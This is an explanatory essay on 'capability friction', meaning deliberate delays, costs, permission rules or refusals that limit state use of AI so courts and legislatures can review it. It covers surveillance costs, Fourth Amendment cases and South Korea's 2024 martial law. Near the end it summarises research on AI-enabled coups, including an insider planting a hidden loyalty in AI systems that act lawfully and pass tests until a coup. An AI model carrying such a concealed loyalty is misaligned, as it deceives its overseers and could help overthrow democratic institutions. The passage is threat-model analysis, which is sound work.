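# Capability Friction: Slowing or Withholding AI from States to Protect Democratic Review

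## What capability friction is and what it is meant to achieve

Capability friction is a deliberate delay, cost, permission rule or refusal that limits what a state can do with artificial intelligence (AI) so that courts, legislatures and the public can review the state's use of it. It mostly applies to agencies that can watch, punish or fight, such as police forces, prosecutors, intelligence services and armies. Lawmakers may impose it on their own government, or an AI supplier may impose it on a government customer.

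A government that wanted to read everyone's letters or arrest every critic has always needed many people to do the work, and some of them might refuse. That need for labour restrained rulers even where the law did not. AI systems now do a growing part of the work, and advocates of capability friction fear that this restraint will disappear before legislatures and courts have replaced it with legal limits. They would delay or deny the state's access to AI in the meantime. Opponents answer that delay also harms people, that a determined government will find the capability elsewhere, and that legislatures may not use the extra time to act.

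### Four forms

A delay sets a minimum period between deciding to use a system and using it. A city council might require its police to publish their plan for a face-recognition system and then wait ninety days before switching it on.

Added cost leaves the use lawful and immediate but makes each instance more expensive, so officials have to choose which uses are worth the money. A legislature could charge an agency's budget for each facial recognition search. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Levels of Friction*, prefers this kind of obstacle in general, because money spent goes to someone else while lost time benefits no one. The argument is weaker for governments than for private individuals, because a fee does little to deter a ministry if the treasury refills its budget.

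A permission rule forbids a use until a named body approves it. Unlike a delay, it does not expire if that body does nothing. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes one for the United States. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", perhaps criminal investigation, prosecution and domestic intelligence, and ban most AI from them by default. The president would then submit each proposed system, with its safeguards and authorised users, for Congress to vote on.

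A supplier or lawmaker withholds a capability by refusing to let a state have it or use it for a given purpose. Gao (2026) notes in *Friction Is a Feature, an Interview with Bruce Schneier* that OpenAI's 2026 contract with the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, forbids the use of OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic, a rival developer, fell into open dispute with the same department over limits of this kind.

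The forms overlap. A ban with an expiry date is a delay, and a permission rule amounts to withholding if the approving body never meets.

### Where the idea comes from

"Capability friction" is not an established term. The nearest match in print, *The Capability-Friction Dynamics* (Najafabadi, Luna-Reyes and DePaula, 2026), uses "friction" differently, to mean a harm that comes from haste. It models how public bodies create "operational legacy friction" and biased services when they rush to deploy AI before putting their data in order.

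The idea draws on three bodies of thought. It takes from constitutional theory the claim that slowness can be a safeguard. Justice Louis Brandeis, for example, said in 1926 that the separation of powers relies on friction among the branches to prevent autocracy. It takes from surveillance law the observation that the expense of following people protected their privacy. It takes from arms control the practice of measuring safety by breakout time, which is how long a state would need to produce material for one weapon after deciding to break its limits. Engineers have contributed methods, including what Paul Ohm and Jonathan Frankle call "desirable inefficiency".

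Jessica Tang and Doga Baskan's interview with Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who writes on AI and democracy, appeared in May 2026 under the title "Friction Is a Feature". In the companion text, a recent statement of the view, Gao calls friction "a pillar of democracy" and credits "selective friction" with tempering the radical impulses of government and forcing participants to deliberate. The phrase "selective friction", and the contrast with friction in general, are Gao's rather than Schneier's. Gao gives language barriers as an example of friction that democracies should be glad to lose. The European Union has 24 official languages, and machine translation helps citizens who would otherwise be shut out because they cannot follow a debate or fill in a form. Gao's opposite example is biometric recognition combined with mass data collection, which removes obstacles that had held authority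 back. These examples leave open who decides which obstacles to keep, and a government will tend to choose the ones in its own way for removal.

Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes AI as "a power-enhancing technology" for judges and legislators as much as for agencies. It also describes AI as equally useful to people who want to distribute power and people who want to concentrate it. On that view, a general slowdown would be a mistake because it would hold back judges and legislators along with the agencies they review.

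### Pauses, red tape and consumer apps

A general pause on AI development would stop companies from training more capable models, regardless of who would use them. Capability friction leaves development alone and restricts one kind of user, the state, in some of its activities. O'Keefe's scheme gives agencies a generous budget to build and test systems for the protected uses, and requires approval only at deployment. Someone can also support one policy without supporting the other. Mowshowitz wants ordinary use of AI to stay as easy as possible and the training of dangerous frontier models to be harder. A person could want police use to be slow whether they accepted both of these positions or rejected both.

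Unintended obstacles also slow governments' adoption of AI. The OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* finds many government AI projects stuck at the pilot stage, with causes including skills gaps, poor access to data, ambiguous regulation, outdated computer systems and aversion to risk. Nobody created these obstacles to give courts time for review. They can slow a benefits office that wants to answer letters sooner as easily as they slow an intelligence service, and the delay does not necessarily give reviewers any new information.

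The line is less clear than it looks, though, because the labour bottleneck was an accident. No constitution set the number of clerks a secret police would need. Mowshowitz calls such an obstacle "load bearing", meaning that people notice what it protected only after someone removes it. The remedy is often to put a different obstacle there on purpose, which is what capability friction proposes. Reformers should therefore check whether any red tape protects people before they clear it away. A similar question arises in the military. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), a national-security publication, argues that doctrine and command climate determine whether officers exercise judgment as an obligation or treat it as friction to minimise.

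In consumer technology, friction means a design that makes a user stop and think. Frischmann and Benesch (2023), in *Friction-In-Design Regulation as 21st Century Time, Place, and Manner Restriction*, give as examples a time delay before a social media post appears and a question that tests whether people understand what they are about to consent to. These designs slow the same person who is expected to reflect, whereas capability friction makes the state wait while somebody else examines what it plans to do. Frischmann and Benesch also have to show that rules on app design can survive the First Amendment's protection of speech, so they liken them to permits for marches and bans on megaphones at night. A legislature that restricts its own police force mostly avoids that problem.

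### The argument in five premises

The case for capability friction rests on five claims.

1. Some limits on state power have been practical, not legal.
2. AI removes those limits faster than law adapts.
3. Friction delays the loss.
4. Reviewers use the time gained.
5. The delay costs less than it protects.

Good evidence supports the claim that practical limits existed. Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, distinguishes surveillance, which records where people go and whom they talk to, from spying, which finds out what they said. Computers made surveillance cheap years ago, but spying still needed a person to listen. McKenzie, in *Cheap cognition and the end of practical obscurity, with Garrison Lovely*, gives an example from finance. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, receives about four million reports of suspicious transactions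 a year. The reports exist for officials to read, but there are so many that almost none are read. O'Keefe adds that the independence of government staff is also a limit. Soldiers and civil servants have reason to refuse an unlawful order because they must obey the law and lack many of the protections that the president enjoys.

It is also fairly clear that AI erodes these limits. Schneier and Penney (2026), in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, write that analysing the contents of communications once needed human analysts but is now automatic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the same point about bulk data in an essay quoted by the magazine The Argument, writing that with AI "it could all be transcribed, interpreted, and triangulated". It is harder to establish that the limits are eroding faster than the law can respond, because these writers describe the pace of erosion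 but not the pace of legislation. Both matter, since friction would be unnecessary if the legislature acted quickly.

Whether friction delays a state depends on how easily the state can get the withheld capability elsewhere. It might turn to another supplier, its own developers or an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's consent. Schneier and Penney say that bans on face recognition "can slow development", but they don't estimate by how much. If one company out of five refuses, the agency may be delayed only by the time it takes to sign a new contract. A statute is stronger if the agency obeys it, because it applies to every supplier and to the agency itself.

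Supporters of capability friction are least sure that reviewers will use the time it gives them. O'Keefe raises the objection that Congress is gridlocked and unpopular, and that a rule requiring its consent could cripple the state. O'Keefe answers that automating the executive without closer oversight would be disastrous, and that Congress should have its own technical office to assess proposals. Yet O'Keefe concedes that such resources are unlikely "to wake Congress from its current slumber". If so, a delay only postpones the same outcome, and a rule requiring permission becomes a ban that nobody voted for.

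O'Keefe describes a system that shows both what capability friction could prevent and what it would give up. The system would combine purchased data, camera footage, mortgage applications and other records the government already holds, look for possible crimes, obtain warrants and recommend prosecutions. It would probably find thousands of offences that nobody had noticed. A malicious government could also use it against its opponents and spare its friends, and defendants rarely succeed in proving selective prosecution. Withholding the system would leave some of those offences unpunished. This tradeoff is hard to weigh because the harm from waiting can be seen in case files and queues, while there is no record of the abuses that waiting prevented.

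### The timing condition

Review can work only if the review window (W) is at least as long as the review time (R) and the reviewer has the power and the will to act. The review window is the time between when a reviewer can first see a state action and when the action becomes hard to undo. The review time is how long a court, legislature or public needs to examine the action and stop or change it. If the window is too short, friction has to lengthen it by at least R − W.

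This is a device for comparing cases, not an established law of politics. It treats "hard to undo" as a single moment, though reversal usually becomes harder gradually. It is still useful for distinguishing the four forms of friction. A delay lengthens the window by a fixed amount. Added cost lengthens it by slowing the work, and how much depends on the agency's budget. A permission rule keeps the window open until the reviewer decides, and withholding keeps it open until the state finds a substitute.

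The review window starts only when the reviewer can see the action, so secrecy can eliminate it no matter how long the wait is. This also applies inside institutions. The War on the Rocks article warns that AI-enabled workflows can narrow a commander's options long before the commander knows there was a choice.

Suppose an interior ministry films a demonstration of 40,000 people and decides to identify all of them and send their names to their employers once the list is complete. A court needs ten days to hear a challenge and issue an order, and it cannot undo the disclosure after the list is sent. A human analyst takes half an hour to identify one face, so the job would take 20,000 hours, or 50 days for 50 analysts working eight hours a day, while software would finish it in six hours.

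| Arrangement | Court can see it | Hard to undo | Window | Ten days available? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts; a newspaper reveals the plan | End of day 3 | End of day 50 | 47 days | Yes |
| Software; a newspaper reveals the plan | End of day 3 | Hour 6 | None | No |
| Software; public notice at the start | Hour 0 | Hour 6 | 6 hours | No |
| Software; notice and a 7-day wait | Hour 0 | Day 7 | 7 days | No |
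| Software; notice and a 14-day wait | Hour 0 | Day 14 | 14 days | Yes |

Between the first row and the second, the court lost 47 days because the ministry bought software, even though no law changed. Unless the court can freeze the plan while it deliberates, the seven-day wait is the worst option in the table, because it delays the ministry by a week and the court still rules three days too late.

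Even the fourteen-day wait achieves nothing if the statute lets judges award compensation but not stop the list, or if judges can stop it but always defer to the ministry. A government could also meet the condition without a wait. If the ministry gave notice when it started the software, a duty judge who could rule within four hours would do so inside the original six-hour window.

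## How the cost of labour has limited surveillance and enforcement

Secretly following one person takes a team, and every police force has a limited number of officers, so supervisors have to choose which suspects are worth the hours. The longer an operation lasts, the better the reason for it has to be. Most people never give the police a good enough reason, so the police don't watch them, even where the law would allow it.

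In *US v. Jones* (2012), a Supreme Court case about a tracking device on a suspect's car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the greatest protections of privacy before computers were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". To watch a car for four weeks, the police would have needed a large team, several vehicles and perhaps an aircraft. Only an unusually important investigation could have justified the expense.

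### The price of following one person

Alito gave no figures, but Bankston and Soltani (2014) did in *Tiny Constables and the Cost of Surveillance*. They put the pay and benefits of an average FBI agent at about $131,000 for 2,600 working hours, or $50 an hour. A car adds about $5 an hour. Covert pursuit needs around five agents or five cars, placed so that one of them can follow whichever way the suspect turns. The last column below shows a million dollars divided by their totals.

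| Method | Cost per hour over 28 days | Total for 28 days | People followed for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent on foot | $50.00 | $33,600 | 29 |
| Five agents on foot, covertly | $250.00 | $168,000 | 5 |
| One car with two agents | $105.00 | $70,560 | 14 |
| Five cars, covertly | $275.00 | $184,800 | 5 |
| One car guided by a radio beeper | $105.30 | $70,760 | 14 |
| GPS device on the suspect's car | $0.36 | $240 | 4,166 |
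| Phone location from T-Mobile | $4.17 | $2,800 | 357 |
| Phone location from AT&T | $1.19 | $800 | 1,250 |
| Phone location from Sprint | $0.04 | $30 | 33,333 |

Newer tracking methods save money by reducing labour. A beeper sends a signal that agents can pick up from two to four miles away, but two agents still have to follow it by car. A GPS device requires one agent to fit and remove it and another to keep watch, which takes four hours of work in all. There is then a service fee of about $40 a month. Agents can track a phone without visiting the suspect.

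Bankston and Soltani use these figures to propose a rule of thumb for judges. If a new technique costs a tenth or less of what the old one cost, its use violates a reasonable expectation of privacy, and the police should need legal authority for it. Beepers pass this test because five-car pursuit costs only about two and a half times as much, but GPS fails because a beeper costs nearly 300 times as much over four weeks. The rule matches the Supreme Court's decisions to allow beeper tracking on public roads in 1983 and to rule against the police over GPS in 2012.

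Bankston and Soltani admit that their threshold, a tenfold fall in cost, is somewhat arbitrary. They compare each technique with the previous generation of technology, so three successive fivefold falls would each stay below the threshold, although together they would make surveillance 125 times cheaper. Their figures also cover only the cost of collecting a location trail, not the cost of reading it. In 2014 a person still had to look at the data. AI mostly reduces the cost of reading, so a court that applied the test to AI would have to count the analysts' hours as well.

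A high price also limits how many people a state can watch, but it doesn't protect anyone the state badly wants to watch. A government that fears one opposition leader will find $184,800 to watch that person. East Germany's security ministry, the Stasi, ran surveillance on a much larger scale, with about 90,000 full-time staff for some 16 million people. At the same ratio, the United States today would have about 1.9 million officers. A state could afford that many, but it would have to recruit, pay and trust them all, and the public would notice.

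### Cost as an unwritten right

Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, argues that a cost of this kind can protect people much as a legal right does. Surden uses the legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld's definition, in which one person's right consists of a duty on other people to refrain from something. A trespass law requires others to stay off a landowner's property, and a tall fence that holds gives the owner much the same protection without the law.

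Surden focuses mainly on barriers that nobody designed, and calls them "latent structural constraints". Court files, for example, have long contained social security numbers and bank details that any member of the public could read. But finding them meant visiting the records office, asking a clerk for the boxes and going through thousands of pages. Few people bothered, so legislators had no reason to pass a law. When courts put searchable files online, this protection disappeared without a vote. Surden compares the result to the repeal of a privacy statute, except that a repeal is public and people can oppose it.

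These barriers tend to fail abruptly. A legal penalty deters only some people, and a legislature can adjust it, but a prohibitive cost stops nearly everyone until a new technology removes it. Surden therefore urges policymakers to identify what a cost protects before the cheaper technology spreads.

Legislators may not have meant to prevent everything that high costs used to prevent. Surden concedes that it is often unclear whether they relied on a cost barrier or never thought about it, and leaves them to decide what to do about the lost protection. He also points out that such barriers block harmless and useful conduct as well as harmful conduct. The difficulty of getting files from a records office hindered historians and journalists as well as identity thieves. A law can be more precise, for example by hiding the bank details in a file and leaving the rest open. On this view, a legislature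 needs to identify and forbid the harmful uses that the expense had prevented, and has no reason to make surveillance expensive again for its own sake.

### How courts have used the argument

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and the police need a judge's warrant for most searches. Its text has not changed since 1791, but the tools of police and criminals have. Kerr (2011), in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, proposes that judges respond by restoring the earlier balance, tightening the rules when a new tool gives the police much more power and loosening them when it helps criminals escape. For example, police need a warrant to point a heat sensor at a house, because the sensor lets them learn about its interior from the street. They can search a car without a warrant, because cars made it easier to carry evidence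 away.

In *An Original Take on Originalism*, Slobogin (2012) objects that Kerr's theory of equilibrium-adjustment does not easily explain many of the Supreme Court's cases and offers little help with the hardest ones. Later rulings fit the theory better. In Stanford Law School's *A Path Forward for the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr cites decisions on phone searches and phone location records, and calls equilibrium-adjustment "now the Supreme Court's adopted methodology". Those decisions are the ones relevant to AI, though they don't resolve Slobogin's objection about the older cases.

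*Jones* was the first of the modern tracking cases. Police fixed a GPS device to Antoine Jones's Jeep without a valid warrant and tracked it for four weeks. All nine justices ruled against the government. Justice Antonin Scalia's majority opinion relied on the physical trespass against the Jeep, while five justices, in two opinions, said that the long tracking itself violated expectations of privacy. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, one of the five, wrote that cheap and secret GPS tracking escapes two ordinary checks on police abuse, "limited police resources and community hostility".

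Scalia doubted that collecting the same information should become unconstitutional because the police did it cheaply. The Court had never treated watching someone in public as a search, so a large team of agents could presumably have followed Jones lawfully for a month. Scalia also asked how long was too long, and whether two days of tracking a dealer in stolen electronics was worse than six months of tracking a suspected terrorist. Surden's argument answers the first objection but provides no rule for where to draw the line. The cost of using agents limited how much the police could follow people, and cheap tracking removes that limit while the law stays the same.

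In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court extended the reasoning to phone location records. Investigators of a series of shop robberies had obtained a suspect's records from wireless carriers without a warrant. The Court held that obtaining seven days of them was a search. It relied partly on Alito's point that following someone for a long time had been "difficult and costly and therefore rarely undertaken". It added that phone records cover everyone, not only suspects, and reach into the past. A team of agents, however large its budget, has to know whom to follow before it starts.

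In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled on a much shorter period in *Chatrie v. United States*. Police had asked Google which phones were within 150 metres of a robbed credit union, and eventually obtained two hours of movements for nine of them. The government argued that so little data did not amount to a search. The Court disagreed and refused to set any minimum, so Scalia's question about duration no longer arises for phone location data. The ruling also goes beyond what cost alone could justify. At Bankston and Soltani's prices, two hours of covert car pursuit costs $550, which a police force can easily afford. But no budget could have bought a record of everyone who had been near the building, made before anyone knew there would be a robbery. Alito, whose passage on cost the majority quoted, dissented in both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*.

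*Chatrie* also records how quickly police take up a method once it becomes easy. Google received its first geofence warrant in 2016. It received 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

The Fourth Amendment cases leave two gaps. First, they concern how the government obtains information, so they give less guidance on new analysis of records it already holds or buys from commercial data brokers. Second, Kerr thinks courts can restore a balance only after a technology has settled down, because judges who rule early are likely to guess wrong, and therefore advises the Supreme Court to wait. That may have been sound advice for beepers and heat sensors. If AI keeps changing every few months, waiting would leave the public without a rule for as long as the change continues, unless courts use Kerr's less favoured alternative of rules that expire.

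### What it would cost to watch every camera

In March 2026, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel estimated what it would cost to use an AI model to monitor every surveillance camera in the United States. He assumed that there are 100 million cameras and that the model processes one still frame from each every ten seconds. Each frame takes 1,000 tokens, the units in which models process text and images, and a million tokens cost $0.10. On these assumptions, the total is about $31.5 billion a year.

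- One camera produces 8,640 frames a day.
- 100 million cameras produce 864 billion frames a day.
- At 1,000 tokens each, that is 864 trillion tokens a day.
- At $0.10 per million tokens, the bill is $86.4 million a day, or about $31.5 billion a year.

The software would cost about $315 a year for each camera. Following one person with five cars for a year, at $275 an hour, would cost $2.4 million, as much as using the software to watch some 7,600 cameras. Having FBI agents watch the cameras instead, with one agent to a screen, would take 337 million agents, nearly the country's whole population. If each agent watched fifty screens, the work would still take 6.7 million agents and cost about $876 billion. Even then, the software would be nearly 28 times cheaper, so it would easily fail Bankston and Soltani's test.

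Patel also assumes that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold each year. The national bill would then drop to about $3 billion after one year, $315 million after two and $32 million after three, an amount a large city could pay.

Patel's number of cameras is plausible. A court brief by employees of OpenAI and Google, quoted in *I want the deal that the US government got*, puts it at approximately 70 million in 2018, which would cost $22 billion on Patel's other assumptions. But the brief counts cameras in parking lots and storefronts, which the government does not control. The government would have to persuade, pay or compel a very large number of owners to connect them, and then transmit the images. If a frame takes up 100 kilobytes, the cameras would send about 86 million gigabytes a day. These costs will not fall tenfold a year just because models get cheaper, and a shopkeeper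 can refuse access until a court orders it.

The estimate also covers only the model's input. If the model wrote a 100-token description of each frame, and output cost four times as much per token as input, the total would rise by 40 percent, or roughly $12.6 billion a year. An agency could avoid most of this added cost by asking for a description only when something matched a list. The ten-second gap between frames is also a weakness, because a car at 35 miles an hour travels about 500 feet in that time. Watching continuously would cost many times more, but a state that only wanted to know who attended a meeting could use far fewer frames.

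Error is the larger difficulty. If a system assesses all 330 million residents and wrongly flags 1 percent of them, it produces 3.3 million false alarms. If it also flags 3,300 people who are planning violence, only about one flag in a thousand is correct, and someone has to work out which. At one hour of an agent's time per flag, checking them all once would cost an affordable $165 million and occupy about 1,270 agents for a year. If the system reassessed everyone daily with the same error rate, the checks would require 463,000 agents and cost $60 billion a year, nearly twice Patel's figure for the cameras.

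So cheap AI moves the labour bottleneck from watching people to checking flags. The need for checking protects the public only if the state cares whether the flags are correct. A government that wants to frighten people can act on all 3.3 million flags, and the mistakes may help it, because behaving well won't make anyone feel safe. An agency can also use a second model to check the flags, which removes the human labour but may repeat the first model's errors. Some of the judgements agencies might ask AI for will be unreliable from the start. The Argument, for example, describes an economics working paper that used photographs of almost 100,000 business graduates to guess their personality traits.

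Written records present fewer of these obstacles because the government often holds them already. For example, FinCEN receives four million suspicious transaction reports a year, which officials hardly read. If an average report runs to 2,000 tokens, a model at Patel's price could read a year's worth for $800. Agents who spent ten minutes on each would need about 667,000 hours, or $33 million. The Treasury could have afforded that, which suggests that records can go unread because officials think reading them is worth less than it costs. Officials do consult the reports when they already have a name in mind. McKenzie notes that agents of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, search the database about a million times a year.

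### When every offence can be found

The cost of labour has limited enforcement as well as surveillance. Dean Ball, whom EconTalk (2026) introduced as the primary staff drafter of America's AI Action Plan, has argued that Americans could tolerate very broad statutes because the government enforced them unevenly. A legislature that writes a broad law relies, often without saying so, on police and prosecutors to ignore most of the conduct it covers. Surden mentions the 65-mile-an-hour speed limit, which also forbids some safe driving at 67. Few people object, because few officers would stop a car for it. If cameras fined every driver at 67, the same law would affect daily life quite differently.

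The same is true of tax, immigration, licensing and benefit rules, which are harder to obey in full than a speed limit. Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026) titles its discussion of how AI could destroy democracy "Country of IRS agents in a datacenter", referring to the US tax agency. It proposes that developers, who already track cyberattacks and biological weapons as serious risks, do the same for the use of AI to collect, analyse or de-anonymise personal data on a mass scale.

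O'Keefe's automated crime-finder would make selective prosecution possible. This is more dangerous than uniform enforcement, which would at least be predictable. If almost everyone has broken some rule, officials can find a genuine charge against almost any critic without the months of investigation they once needed.

The law professor Matthew Tokson argues that AI surveillance could make a democracy drift towards authoritarian rule without a coup. In his account, officials can monitor and punish more people while depending on fewer subordinates who might refuse. Their opponents become more cautious, and elections and protests become less able to remove or restrain them. Each increase in surveillance can look like a reasonable response to crime, so there may be no single moment at which the public would resist. Justice Sotomayor expressed a similar fear in *Jones*, that people speak and associate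 less freely when they know the government may be watching. Tokson's argument is a forecast, and established democracies offer little direct evidence for or against it because none has had surveillance this cheap for long.

There is some evidence from China on part of this mechanism. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues (2023) identified 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 in a database of news events, and combined these with almost three million Chinese government procurement contracts. Local governments bought significantly more face-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their area, and also bought more high-resolution cameras.

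It was harder to show that the technology worked. Places often buy face recognition because they expect trouble, so simply comparing their protest levels with those of other places would be misleading. The study instead used changes in the weather, which affects how much people protest and which local governments can't control. Weather that favoured protest led to less unrest in areas that had already bought more face recognition than it did elsewhere. The companies that won the contracts also went on to produce more software, including products for commercial customers, so repression helped to pay for further development.

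This is good evidence that officials bought the technology to control unrest, and moderately good evidence that it succeeded. The study acknowledges that it cannot estimate the technology's effect on unrest directly. The areas that bought it may also have strengthened their policing in other ways, and a database built from news reports will miss protests that no outlet covered. The study supports the claim that face recognition helps a government suppress protest, but because the Chinese state was already authoritarian before it bought the cameras, the study cannot show whether the technology would turn a democracy into an autocracy.

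### The case for cheaper surveillance

The practical limits that protected innocent people also protected criminals. In *Chatrie*, a robber forced a manager at gunpoint to open a safe and left with $195,000. Police learned from witnesses and camera footage that the robber seemed to be using a phone, but they had no further leads. They then obtained Google data on 19 phones and narrowed these to nine and then three, one of which belonged to Okello Chatrie, whom a grand jury later charged. The Supreme Court accepted that the method can solve crimes that are otherwise hard to solve, though it noted some uncertainty about how often it works. The 11,000 warrants of 2020 are evidence that police wanted the data, but not of how many cases it solved.

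Victims, like suspects, have a claim on the state. When surveillance is expensive, police reserve it for offences they consider important, and a burglary in a poor district may never qualify. Cheaper tools could extend serious investigation to people who have never received it. Keeping the labour bottleneck harms victims whose cases go unsolved for lack of officers, and no court will review that harm.

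The objection to Ball's argument is that uneven enforcement is unjust in itself. Officers who can stop only a few of the people who break a rule must choose whom to stop, and they may choose by race, neighbourhood or personal dislike. A camera that fines every speeding driver removes that choice. Full enforcement also makes bad laws harder to keep. Legislators can leave an excessive statute in place for decades if it mostly affects people without influence, but they would hear complaints within days if it were enforced against their own supporters.

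This objection is strong for simple offences with small penalties, where a machine can measure the conduct and every offender gets the same fine. It is weaker for offences that require a prosecutor, because AI can make detection uniform while still leaving officials to choose whom to charge, from a far longer list. Full enforcement would also take time to correct bad laws, because a legislature has to notice the complaints, then draft and pass an amendment. Meanwhile, the state would be fully enforcing laws that legislators never expected it to enforce fully.

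## How officials who refuse, delay or disclose have limited rulers

A ruler who can pay for enough police and soldiers still has to get them to obey. The people who carry out orders may refuse, work slowly, resign or tell a newspaper. This limit is separate from the labour bottleneck because it depends on what officials are willing to do, not how many the state can afford. AI could remove it by taking over officials' work, or by monitoring the remaining officials so closely that they no longer dare to delay.

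### Why software would resist less and reveal less

American officials who break the law for a president risk prosecution under a later administration. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *AI and the Rule of Law*, add that the law protects officials who refuse to do so from punishment at work, and that officials also have their own political and moral commitments. An AI system cannot lose a job or go to prison. O'Keefe and colleagues expect agencies to optimise their systems for obedience unless the law requires otherwise.

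They make a similar argument about disclosure. Insiders exposed the My Lai massacre, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers in 1968, and the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Agencies will build AI systems to keep government secrets, so these systems will not leak. Officials who know this may give the most controversial work to AI systems, and the acts most worth exposing would then be the first to have no human witnesses. It may also be hard to prove who was responsible. If software hacks a rival politician, the attack may leave no evidence that a government agency ran it.

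These predictions describe what happens by default. Developers already train commercial models to refuse some requests, so the developer and the buyer choose how obedient a system is. Software can also keep a complete log of its actions, which few human conspirators would do. But a log exposes nothing unless someone outside the agency can read it. The buyer here is the executive, which has little reason to pay for a system that reports on its own conduct. The predicted default is therefore plausible, though a legislature could change it.

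*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) describes how a president could control officials without replacing them. The US executive branch has nearly three million employees, while a president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 issues. Officials decide everything else, and they can stall an instruction, misread it or not know what the president wants. An administration could train a model on the president's speeches, orders and social media posts, then route every memo and recommendation through it. The model would flag anything that departed from the president's predicted wishes. It would also supply a presidential opinion on matters the president had never considered, such as organic food labels. The White House would check a sample of the model's decisions to keep it accurate.

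Stalling works only while superiors fail to notice it, and software that reads every memo would detect it. Rozenshtein gives the example of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body of the Trump administration, which in 2025 used Meta's open-weight model Llama 2 to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them deferred resignation. That is a much smaller task than checking three million people for loyalty. Still, the government manages its email systems centrally, its employees have little legal privacy on them, and Meta had no way to withhold a model whose weights it had already released.

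In The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, the law professor Michael Livermore argues that even an elected government should meet resistance from its own institutions, because officials who argue back can stop hasty or tyrannical decisions. He accepts "algocracy", in which algorithms support institutions that people still run, but opposes "algoarchy", in which nobody is left who could object. Keeping a human in the loop does not prevent algoarchy if the humans sit alone in cubicles and click "approve". Some people would welcome software that applied the president's wishes everywhere. The unitary executive theory holds that the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, whom the whole nation elects, so such software might seem to make government more democratic. Rozenshtein presents this as the theory's absurd conclusion, and Livermore's argument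 is a fuller reply.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators have needed soldiers, civil servants and workers. AI could end that dependence, they argue, if a head of state openly deployed systems loyal to one person, an insider at a developer planted a hidden loyalty in systems that appear to serve the state, or a few people kept the most capable systems for themselves. Hidden loyalty is especially hard to detect, because a system that behaves lawfully until the day of the coup would pass most tests. Nobody has yet attempted such a coup, so the best evidence on how much subordinates matter comes from coups that relied on people.

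### South Korea, 3 December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, faced an opposition majority in the National Assembly that was cutting his budget and impeaching his officials. On the night of 3 December 2024 he declared martial law on television. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demand it, so to end it, at least 151 lawmakers had to reach the chamber and vote before soldiers could stop them.

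| Time | Minutes after declaration | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 22:27 | 0 | Yoon declares martial law |
| 22:46 | 19 | A colonel first refuses to let army helicopters fly over Seoul |
| 23:11 | 44 | The helicopters receive clearance |
| 23:48 | 81 | Special forces reach the Assembly |
| 00:36 | 129 | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building |
| 00:48 | 141 | Lawmakers open their session |
| 00:50 | 143 | Yoon and the defence minister order commanders to break into the chamber |
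| 01:02 | 155 | Lawmakers vote 190 to 0 to end martial law |
| 01:11 | 164 | Troops begin to withdraw |
| 01:14 | 167 | A helicopter lands with more troops |
| 04:30 | 363 | The cabinet ends martial law |

According to ICONnect, a constitutional law blog, the colonel, Kim Moon-sang of the Capital Defense Command, refused the helicopters clearance three times because their crews would not say clearly why they were coming, which delayed them by 40 minutes. Kang and Kim (2026) obtained the helicopters' radio transcripts for *On the day martial law was declared*, and these show a wait of only about 12 minutes outside Seoul. The Asia Business Daily reports that the troops arrived 48 minutes late because an aviation unit had assumed the mission would not go ahead and had not prepared. The wait for clearance may be part of those 48 minutes, but it is unclear how much of the delay the colonel caused.

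Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun, who commanded the special forces, told prosecutors that the defence minister called him at least ten times that night, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-defense minister pressured troops to enter Assembly during martial law* (2024). Yoon also called and told him to break down the doors and drag the lawmakers out. Kwak's field commanders reported, "We cannot proceed," and he told them to stay where they were. An officer who overheard Yoon's calls to another commander testified that Yoon wanted four men to drag out each lawmaker and gunfire to open the door if necessary, according to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*.

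Yoon had enough soldiers to block the Assembly's vote by removing lawmakers. Removing 40 of the 190 would have left the Assembly one vote short. At four soldiers per lawmaker, that would have taken 160 soldiers, about a tenth of the roughly 1,580 deployed that night.

Other units hesitated as well. Colonel Yoon Bi-na, legal director of the Defense Counterintelligence Command, and all six colleagues in its legal office objected to an order to seize the National Election Commission's servers. Some of the troops sent to the commission dawdled at rest stops or ate noodles at a convenience store.

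The police did more of what Yoon wanted. They blockaded the Assembly, and some lawmakers had to climb over its walls. The police chief, Cho Ji-ho, later testified that the armed forces had also asked the police to help locate and detain 15 people, including party leaders (Human Rights Watch, 2024). In December 2025 the Constitutional Court removed Cho from office, finding that he had "actively disrupted" the legislature (Associated Press, *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*, 2025). The court also found that he knew Yoon's orders were unlawful (Newsday).

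The same court had removed Yoon in April 2025. In *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, it attributed the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and "the passive performance of duties by the military and police". It added that their passivity did not make Yoon's conduct any less serious. The ruling gives this explanation in one sentence and is not a study of why the plan failed, but the explanation fits the testimony that few officers openly defied their orders and many carried them out slowly or only in part.

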